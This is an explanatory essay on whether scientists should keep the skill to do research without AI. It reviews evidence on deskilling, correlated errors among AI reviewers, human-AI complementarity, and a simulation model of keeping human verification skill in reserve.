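# Should scientists preserve the ability to work without AI?

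## What is the disagreement about?

Scientists now delegate to AI systems much of the work through which earlier generations learned to do research, such as searching the literature, writing analysis code, fitting models, and drafting papers. They disagree about whether people should keep the ability to do that work without AI. Some think this ability protects against AI errors and a gradual loss of understanding. Others expect it to become obsolete, as skill with a slide rule did, and think the time needed to maintain it would be better spent on harder problems.

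Suppose a doctoral student in ecology has twenty years of bird counts from two hundred sites and wants to know whether a species is declining. She gives the files to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out work in many steps. By evening the agent has written and run code to clean the counts, fitted a statistical model and drafted a paper that reports no decline. Her supervisor must decide whether to believe it. He can rerun the code, but that will show only that the same files give the same answer. He can ask a second AI system to review the work. Or he can read the code himself, and if he has spent enough summers entering field data, he may notice that the agent discards every blank cell as a missing record. The volunteers who collected these counts left a cell blank when they saw no birds, so the analysis omits sites once the species has disappeared from them, which makes the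 species look stable.

A second AI system might also have caught this mistake, particularly if someone had written down what a blank meant. People disagree about how far a laboratory can rely on such a check, and how much it should spend on keeping people who would catch the mistake themselves.

The supervisor relies on unassisted skill to read the code. Unassisted skill is the ability to do a scientific task to a stated standard without AI help. The standard matters because many people who once took a statistics course could fit a model alone, but far fewer could fit one good enough to publish. He is trying to validate the result, which means establishing whether it is correct and supports the claim made from it. The agent's arithmetic may have been faultless, but the claim about the species still did not follow. Scientists can also validate a result by repeating the study or doing a new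 count in the field, so how much validation depends on unassisted skill is an open question.

The student was offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Scientists were offloading to statisticians, technicians and graduate students long before AI. If her supervisor stops analysing data himself, he risks deskilling, which is losing a skill through lack of use. The student risks never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. He may get his skill back with some practice, but she would have to learn hers for the first time, possibly from people who no longer have it.

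### What AI does in research in late 2026

The student used an ordinary kind of agent. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls software an "agentic scientific system" if it can generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and prepare a report, without acting on the physical world. Only a minority of researchers were using such systems early in the year. For *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. They found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

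Use has gone much further inside the companies that build AI systems. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, as of mid-August, agents in its research organisation contributed 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failing at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, the writing of software that runs a finished model. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, so these figures are a poor guide to AI use in laboratories that grow cells or pour concrete.

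The best figures for science as a whole describe how scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also spending substantial time verifying the AI's output. Scientists often give AI the student's task, data analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on some 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude, and data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary version and 48.1% in the coding agent.

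*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. They may also have checked other output in ways the messages don't show, such as by reading code line by line after closing the chat. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's account of the same study, reports that about 45% of the scientists who answered a survey said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably like AI more than their colleagues do. The companies behind all these studies also sell the AI systems, though the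 findings about checking and failure are hardly favorable to their products.

### What people fear losing

The best-known numbers on professional worry come from medicine. In June 2026 the journal Nature reported a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI; Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* is a reprint of that report. The publisher Wolters Kluwer ran the survey, and its chief medical officer spoke about the results to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors used AI for work at least once a week, against 38% a year before. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 73% of clinicians also said they were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically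 valid without consulting an outside source. Many respondents must therefore have been worried about their skills in general and confident in the particular skill of spotting a bad answer. Neither response measures a skill. (Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, one of the reference works clinicians consult to check AI answers, and so has some interest in the worry.)

Doctors worry about their juniors as well. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* summarises a separate survey in which 88% of physicians felt at least mild apprehension about losing skills to AI, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of current medical students and residents. The concern about trainees is never-skilling, although the headline uses the word "deskilling".

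No comparable survey covers scientists, but some voice the same fear. Mol (2026), a working researcher, writes in the essay *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that skill atrophy is the most common fear he hears about using AI. For *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, 母 (2026) asked scientists whether research ability will decline, and they disagreed. Luo Tao, who works on dams and concrete, sees graduate students ask a language model for a research topic before they have looked at a structure. He finds that their "innovations" are mostly recombinations of existing work, whereas the good questions in his field start from an odd crack or a strange run of monitoring data. Chen Xiaole, a pharmacist, answered that research ability will not decline, because its meaning changes along with the tools.

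### The insurance view and the moving-up view

The insurance view holds that scientists must keep their own skills to protect against AI errors, AI outages and lost understanding. Its defenders need not think that AI is worse than people on average. AI systems make mistakes, and a second system trained on much the same text may repeat them, whereas a person who has done the work can draw on knowledge from outside that text. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that published papers leave out much of what researchers in a laboratory know, such as which protocols need undocumented adjustments and which measurements are artefacts. An experienced researcher can recognise a curve with the wrong shape without being able to explain fully how, and a model cannot learn that knowledge from papers that don't contain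 it. Such skill takes years to build and can fade unnoticed. If a field discovers that it needs the skill only after the last practitioners have retired, it cannot rebuild it quickly, and it may already have based ten years of work on a wrong result.

The moving-up view holds that scientists should let skills lapse once a tool has taken them over, and put the effort into higher-level work. Unaided scientists make plenty of mistakes too, and practising something a machine does better takes time away from designing experiments. Chen's own field shows the gain. He used to work out the structure of natural peptides by assigning fragments from a mass spectrometer one by one, and it took weeks or months to get from a crude extract to a single pure peptide of known structure. A Chinese team working on marine proteins started with thousands of candidate sequences, used AI screening as part of its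 search to reach 96 high-confidence candidates, and tested 20 of them in the laboratory. The laboratory tests would show whether the screening had worked, so nobody had to redo it by hand. On this view, scientists should check results at a higher level too, through better experiments, automatic tests and, in mathematics, proofs that a computer certifies.

Both sides want people to keep judgement about what is worth doing and what to believe, but they disagree about where that judgement comes from. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions. People made most of the decisions about what to do, Claude made most of those about how to do it, and users with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. The finding that expertise helps people direct an AI seems to favour moving up to directing AI, but it cannot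 show that people will go on acquiring expertise that way. The sessions ran from October 2025 to April 2026, so most of the experts in them must have learned their subjects before such agents existed.

### Four reasons for keeping a skill

People who argue for keeping a skill often give several reasons together, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The supervisor with the bird counts wants to catch errors. To find out whether his skill helps, researchers would need to give faulty analyses to people who can do such work themselves and to people who cannot, and compare how many faults each group finds. They would also need to measure what easier checks find. If a second AI system reliably catches everything he would have caught, he loses this reason for keeping his skill.

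Another reason to preserve the ability is to keep working when the tool is unavailable. A service can fail, its price can rise, or a company can withdraw access, and Mol worries that universities will depend on firms that set the conditions for using their models. The relevant evidence is how often such interruptions happen, what is lost by waiting them out, and how people perform without the tool. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated (non-AI) software for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Experienced endoscopists in Poland also found fewer precancerous growths on days without their AI system. This reason looks weaker in most of science than in a clinic, where a patient on the table can't wait. An ecologist can usually wait a week for the service to come back or switch to another one.

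Scientists might also keep a skill in order to understand their results, even if every result were right and the tool never failed. Ye Tao, another of the scientists in the Guangming Daily discussion, gives an example from his work on combining sensors. When a camera and a motion sensor fall out of sync, a researcher ought to ask where the error comes from, what difference one millisecond makes compared with three, and whether to correct it in hardware or software. A student who asks an AI gets a fix and may never learn when it will stop working. Accuracy figures don't measure this kind of understanding, so testing it means asking people to explain the result, predict where the method breaks down and answer objections. It is also unclear how much of the work people must do themselves to gain that understanding. Mol sets up his own AI tool to question him until he has reasoned his way through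 a problem, instead of giving him straight answers, so he gets some practice while still using the tool.

Scientists may also want to keep a skill for its own sake, because they find the work satisfying or because it is part of what being a scientist means to them. This reason rests on what people value, so error rates have no bearing on it, though surveys can record how much scientists care and funders can decide whether to pay for it. It is easily confused with the other reasons. *Astronomy researchers are panicking as AI systems rapidly grows* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that astrophysicists fear AI is destroying the painful thinking that once led to great discoveries. A machine that makes more discoveries would address this fear if they value the thinking for the discoveries it leads to, but not if they value it for its own sake.

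### Why the question is hard to settle

AI improves people's work while taking away their practice, so good results don't show what they could do alone. In a randomised trial described in Scientific American, researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told the magazine that people in this position perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". The trial was small and tested people on something they had first seen that day, so it is better evidence about learning than about what happens to an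 expert over ten years. Still, people whose job is to check work need to be good at diagnosing errors.

Researchers can lose a skill without anyone noticing if AI improves at the same time. Suppose a research group's drafts contain 100 errors. An AI reviewer finds 80 of them and the people find half of the remaining 20, so the group catches 90. Five years later, the improved reviewer finds 90 by itself, and the people, out of practice, find none of the last ten. The group still catches 90. A defender of the moving-up view can fairly say that nobody is worse off. A defender of the insurance view will reply that people in practice would have found five of the last ten, making 95. That reply assumes they would still find half, but the errors that a better reviewer misses are probably harder to find. To find out who is right, the group would have to measure the people separately from the AI,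 and it has little reason to do so while the total looks fine.

Asking people how good they are is a poor substitute, as the confident clinicians suggest. The student is also harder to assess than her supervisor. One can compare his work now with his work of ten years ago, but she has never analysed data alone, so one has to compare her with students who learned without an agent, and they are becoming hard to find. Her supervisor could take the agent away for one project to see what she does, but she would finish later, perhaps with a worse paper, while competing with students who kept their agents.

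## Why might human skill be needed as insurance, and how much of it?

The best-known argument for the insurance view comes from the control rooms of factories and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over when something went wrong. She argued that automation takes away the practice operators need to take over.

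An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may now be inexperienced again. When he takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. His understanding of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. She thought that operators develop this understanding only by acting on the process and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace it. In 1983 the people watching the automated plants were former manual operators, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have had those skills. The supervisor with the bird counts and his student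 are in much the same position as these two generations of operators.

Watching the computer is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator also has to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than he does. He can't follow its decisions as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to do anything.

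Scientists have some advantages over plant operators. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed, and the supervisor can spend a week on the bird counts. She also noted that a plant that is cheap and simple to shut down can shut down automatically, and a scientist can usually delay a paper. However, a failing plant often sets off an alarm, whereas an analysis that discards the wrong rows produces a paper with no sign that anything is wrong.

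### The argument in steps

Applied to science, the insurance argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems will sometimes give wrong results or be unavailable, and some of those occasions will matter.
2. The other available checks, such as automatic tests and second AI systems, will miss some of the wrong results or be unavailable too.
3. People who can do the work without AI would catch a useful share of what those checks miss.
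4. People keep this ability only through practice, and routine use of AI removes the practice.
5. Once people have lost the ability, they can't rebuild it before the errors do harm.
6. Keeping enough of the ability in advance costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all six steps are true of some skill, scientists should deliberately maintain it. A defender of the moving-up view can agree that AI makes mistakes and still reject any of the other five. The argument also has to be made separately for each skill, since people might be good at catching one kind of error and useless at catching another. A skill is load-bearing if losing it would let through errors that no other available check would catch.

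The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is still thin. When working without AI, the Polish endoscopists mentioned earlier found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections to this study. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. Two other measures, the number of growths per procedure and the detection of advanced ones, did not fall significantly. The paper finds better support in aviation, where automation has left pilots' hand skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Checking a scientific analysis is closer to diagnosis than to hand skill, so the aviation evidence favours the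 insurance view, but it doesn't show how fast a scientist would forget how to read analysis code.

### Why a worse checker can catch more

Whether losing the skill would let errors through depends on whether people provide an independent check, which means they tend to make different mistakes from the system they are checking.

Some invented figures show why. An AI system reviews work containing 10,000 errors and misses 5% of them, or 500. A human reviewer working alone misses 40%. If her misses are independent of the AI's, she also misses 40% of those 500, which leaves 200 errors, or 2% of the total. A second AI working alone also misses only 5%, but it has learned from much the same text as the first, and it misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed. That leaves 300 errors, or 3%. The human reviewer removes 100 more of the remaining errors than the second AI does, even though she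 is eight times as likely to miss an error when working alone.

The calculation multiplies two numbers:

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

The calculation doesn't use the second checker's overall accuracy. If the second AI's misses were independent of the first's, it would leave only 25 errors, and nobody would need the human reviewer. She could also be less useful than the example assumes. If the first AI catches everything obvious, she might miss 70% of the subtle errors that remain and leave 350, which is more than the second AI does. So the insurance argument needs evidence about which errors AI systems miss, and how many of those a person or another AI would find.

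### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 language models had answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. (This 60% is the share of joint errors on which two models agree. The invented 60% above is how often the second AI fails when the first has failed.)

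Two papers from 2026 measure how often models fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. To summarise the overlap, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

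effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of task. That comparison is biased in people's favor, though, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the correct one.

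Errors overlap more among the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. The hypothetical second AI is therefore about as independent as real models from rival companies were on this task.

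Other studies are more encouraging about using a second AI, and their tasks look more like checking science. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and the other systems together caught 22 of the 29 it missed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of planted errors and all the models together caught 83.3%, so the others found about two-fifths of what the best one missed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the sets of mistakes made by three frontier models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Independent errors would also overlap to some extent, so these percentages don't measure correlation directly, but they are far lower than they would be if the models all made the same mistakes.

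The difference may come from the tasks. A multiple-choice question has few wrong answers, while a paper has hundreds of places to check, and different systems check different ones. Combining their reviews also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If every system raises twenty groundless objections, somebody has to go through them.

It does seem worth checking an AI's work with a different AI. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own rather than another model's. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a top model from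 another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been the better reviewer.

All the systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, each of which he had made by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes. It cites an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of the time. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, but they did not share the AI systems' particular weakness with omissions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the physicians and the AI systems did different tasks. Still, catching omissions is a plausible candidate for a skill that science needs people to keep, and the damage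 in the bird counts also came from something missing.

### When people make the same mistakes as the AI

People tend to make errors on the same questions as AI models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a factual claim was true. Committees of three paid online raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so people were a more independent check than a second model.

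The advantage was modest. If somebody always knew which of two sources to believe, a human committee paired with a model would have been right 78–79% of the time, compared with 75% for the two models paired with each other. People got 37.5% of all questions wrong, but 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If the human reviewer in the invented example missed 63% of the 500 errors the AI missed, she would leave about 315, slightly more than the second AI. The raters were not specialists, and an ecologist who has collected bird counts might do much better on an ecological analysis. But the case for human skill as insurance can't rest on the assumption that a person's overall accuracy also applies to the errors an AI misses.

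Ambiguous and unusual cases are hard for both human specialists and AI. In medicine, for example, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that lesions that are difficult for radiologists to diagnose on a mammogram are also difficult for AI.

People also copy the AI's mistakes. In another part of the study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had failed then fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their accuracy on the questions it had answered correctly rose. This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, though the study did not isolate the cause. If the effect is real, a supervisor who reads the agent's explanation before looking at the data may lose much of the independence that made his check valuable. Shi and colleagues suggest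 testing whether people do better when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

The overlap could also grow if a person and an AI rely on the same faulty reference. If the bird survey's manual wrongly defined blank cells as missing records, a supervisor who had never collected counts would probably repeat the agent's mistake. A student who learned data analysis mainly from an AI might also pick up its habits, which would make her a less independent check than her supervisor, even if she scored as well on an ordinary test.

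Independent human judgment is no use as a check on AI without some skill, since a coin toss is independent too. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs of damage, such as damaged goods and car dents, from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another and largely uncorrelated with people's. On images from one of the best generators, the models caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes, which left people plenty of room to help. But people were right 48.5% of the time on that generator's images, no better than guessing.

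Weaker AI systems can also serve as independent checkers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of frontier models and those of small models that anyone can download. Adding five of these small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the three best models alone reached 93.3%. A laboratory that wants checkers with different weaknesses might therefore find some among cheap AI systems before paying to keep people in practice.

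### Skill as a stock that runs down

If people do add something, a laboratory has to decide how much skill to keep. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this decision mathematically. In the model, an organisation has an automated checker that usually works but is sometimes unavailable, and staff who can also find errors. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping the staff in practice.

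The model treats human skill as a stock, rather like water in a leaking tank. Each period some of it drains away, and practice and training add to it after a delay:

skill next period = surviving share × skill now + new practice and training

It also assumes that evidence from independent sources adds up. Gan and Gan measure evidence with a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which psychologists use to describe how well someone can tell two things apart, in this case faulty work and sound work. A d′ of zero means guessing. The squares of d′ from different sources can simply be added:

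d′² = basic evidence + human skill + the checker's evidence

The basic evidence is what people without special training would notice. The last term falls to zero when the checker fails. If the organisation accepts mistakenly flagging 5% of sound work, the share of errors it detects is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The limit on false alarms is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

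Each additional piece of evidence helps less than the last, so a better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works. For example, if staff have a skill of 2 and basic evidence of 0.25, the formula shows that one more unit of skill raises detection from 68.3% to 75.8% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, but only from 99.57% to 99.70% with a strong checker that contributes 16. If either checker fails, the extra unit raises detection from 44.2% to 56.3%. With a checker that works 80% of the time, the unit catches an average of 8.4 more errors in every hundred if the checker is weak, but only 2.5 if it is strong. Practice costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the strong checker has good reason to pay for less of it.

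This reasoning holds across the whole range if the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. Under stricter limits, a weak checker and a skilled person can make each other more useful over part of the range, because neither alone has enough evidence to justify an objection.

Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each loses 15% of its skill per period, and its checker is unavailable 20% of the time, usually in long stretches. Each foresees the decay, bears all the harm from missed errors and chooses the cheapest combination of practice, training and errors. The table shows where they end up after a long stretch with the checker available.

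| Outcome in the simulation by Gan and Gan | Weak checker | Intermediate checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected 5 periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
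| Errors detected 10 periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weak checker with the strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no special training would detect 12.6%, so the staff working with the strong checker have kept very little of their skill. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, and it doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or short-sighted. The organisation with the strong checker chose to let the skill go because keeping it wasn't worthwhile.

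The organisation recovers fairly quickly once it starts retraining, and after ten periods it is only six points behind. The model doesn't specify how long a period is. If a period is a week, the organisation is weakened for a couple of months. If it is a year, as it might be for a skill that people learn during a doctorate, the weakness lasts much of a decade.

### How large a reserve?

A reserve skill is one that people seldom use but that some of them keep for the occasions when the usual tool fails. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why the reserve has to be larger than the amount the organisation will need on the day of the failure. Let the required skill be 1, let 10% of skill disappear each period, and let new training take effect four periods after the failure. The organisation has to get through the present decision and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts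 with exactly 1, it has 0.9 at the next decision, then 0.81, then 0.729, and it falls short at all three. To have 1 left at the last of them, it needs a starting skill S such that

S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

It therefore needs about 37% more than the bare requirement. The margin grows quickly with the delay. If training took ten periods to take effect, the organisation would need 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.58 times the requirement. It would need less if people already in training were due to finish in time, or if checking by hand during the failure restored people's skill. Promising to retrain people after the tool fails doesn't reduce the requirement, because the training would take effect only after the decisions it was meant to protect.

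The required skill depends on what share of errors the organisation insists on catching. In the simulation, people working without the checker need a skill of 2.46 to detect half of the errors and 8.31, more than three times as much, to detect 90%. A laboratory that wants its people to replace a very good AI checker completely will find this level of skill hard to maintain, but one that wants them to catch the worst failures for a while may not.

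Gan and Gan calculate the cost of the lower target, which requires each organisation to hold enough skill at all times to detect at least 50% of errors if the checker fails. The cost combines spending on skill with the harm from missed errors, in arbitrary units. The target adds nothing to the cost with the weak and intermediate checkers, because those organisations would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. This is still well below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker, so an organisation in the model can switch to the strong checker, keep a modest reserve of skill and lower its total cost.

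Whether an organisation chooses to keep this skill depends partly on who suffers from its mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. Laboratories may be in this position, because a wrong published result harms the groups that spend years building on it as well as its authors. If so, individual laboratories will keep less skill than would be best for science as a whole, and a funder might reasonably pay for some of it.

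How much skill an organisation should keep in reserve depends on the pattern of its checker's failures as well as their total length. Gan and Gan compare two checkers that are each unavailable 20% of the time. One fails at random from period to period, and the other fails rarely but for long stretches. During a long failure, the first unit of skill is worth 4.38 in the model's cost units, against 2.46 with the random failures, because skill that the organisation builds now will probably still be needed next period.

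### How far to trust the model

All these figures come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured a fall in detection to 21.5% in a real laboratory. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate the mechanism in their model, and they propose tests with deliberately planted errors to estimate the model's quantities in real organisations. Regulators already require recent practice from airline pilots and reactor operators, but those rules specify hours and landings, which don't show how much skill a scientific laboratory would need.

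The model also gives the moving-up view a good deal of support. Better checking lowers the total expected cost from 1.835 per period with the weak checker to 0.701 with the strong one. Over a long run, including failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. The organisation with the strong checker does worse during failures, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%, but the checker works most of the time. Someone who cares only about the total number of errors would do better with the strong checker, despite the loss of skill. The case for a reserve is stronger if errors during a failure are unusually harmful or common, for example because the same change in the data both disables the checker and introduces mistakes.

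An organisation may also have cheaper protection than human skill. It can postpone the decision, keep a second automated checker that doesn't fail together with the first, or accept more false alarms for a while. If the organisation with the strong checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, its detection rate at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. Staff would then send back one sound analysis in five, which a laboratory could probably tolerate for a month. Gan and Gan conclude that with such alternatives the necessary human reserve can be small or zero.

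The assumption that evidence adds up is more doubtful. It requires people and the checker to be independent sources, and the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured suggests that they often aren't. This overlap would usually reduce what a person adds while the checker is working, giving the organisation even less reason to maintain the skill, but it would make no difference once the checker had stopped contributing. A tool might also help people use their expertise instead of replacing it. A better checker could then make skill more valuable, and the model's main result would not hold.

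In the model, the organisation notices when a checker fails. But a checker can also fail unnoticed, for instance when a laboratory starts using a new kind of data on which the AI has never been reliable. Nobody then postpones anything or starts retraining. In the simulation's terms, if the strong checker stopped contributing, staff skill would stay at 0.48 and detection would stay near 21.5% until someone noticed. Staff working with the weak checker would detect about 75% if their skill carried over to the new data, but the true figure would probably be lower because the cases would be unfamiliar to them too.

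## What is the case for letting skills go?

Arguments for the moving-up view are much older than AI. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead attacked the common advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He held that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ...". According to *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's “Introduction to Mathematics”* (2024), this is one of the book's most widely quoted sentences, and in it Whitehead foretold the rise of automation.

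Whitehead's own example was the way people write numbers. Before Arabic numerals came to Europe, even dividing one whole number by another took great mathematical ability. By 1911 a large share of western Europeans could do it, because they had good notation and had gone to school. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only rarely and should save for decisive moments. Many mathematicians of his day disliked arithmetic and weren't especially good at it, and he saw no harm in that.

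However, someone who divides with Arabic numerals still does the division. She follows rules that always give the right answer if she applies them correctly, and she can check every line. A scientist who hands an analysis to an AI agent may see none of the steps, and the agent can be wrong. Whitehead explains why people want to stop thinking about routine work, but he doesn't show that they can safely stop when a fallible system does it.

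### Cordasco's dilemma

Carlo Cordasco makes such a case in *No, AI won't deskill students* (2026), a blog essay he wrote after the University of Chicago announced in June 2026 that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude. People value skills for the pleasure and independence they bring, but he sets those reasons aside and considers only the loss of abilities that people still need. Hardly anyone can now do long division on paper with confidence, and he thinks they have lost nothing, because they no longer need to do it.

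He then argues that nobody has to make a special effort to preserve a skill, whether or not the AI is good at the task. If the AI is bad at it, people still need at least enough skill to notice its mistakes. A student who relies on the AI without learning to catch its errors will get a poor mark, so if she wants to do well, she will learn to catch them. If the AI is reliably good at the task, people no longer need the skill and lose nothing by letting it go.

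Cordasco admits a messier case, in which a student needs a skill but finds out only when it is too late to learn it. He blames this on universities that give good marks to fluent, empty work. Students copied and crammed long before AI, although AI has made avoiding the work almost effortless. He proposes fixing the assessment and letting students keep using AI.

When the AI is bad at a task, the argument depends on somebody recognising bad work. A teacher who sets an exercise usually knows the right answer, but in research nobody knows it yet. The reviewers of the bird paper would read that the species is stable, and the paper might not mention how the agent treated blank cells. If they accepted it, the student would get the same reward as for a correct paper and would not find out what she had failed to learn. A later count might expose the mistake, but perhaps only after she had moved to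 another job.

Career rewards may not help scientists keep these skills either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who had adopted AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who had not. Adopters also tend to receive more citations and reach leadership roles earlier, according to research cited in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026). They may have been more productive to begin with, and much of the AI in those papers predates agents. The figures don't show that their work was worse. But a hiring committee that counts papers and citations would be unlikely to notice whether a candidate could still check an analysis.

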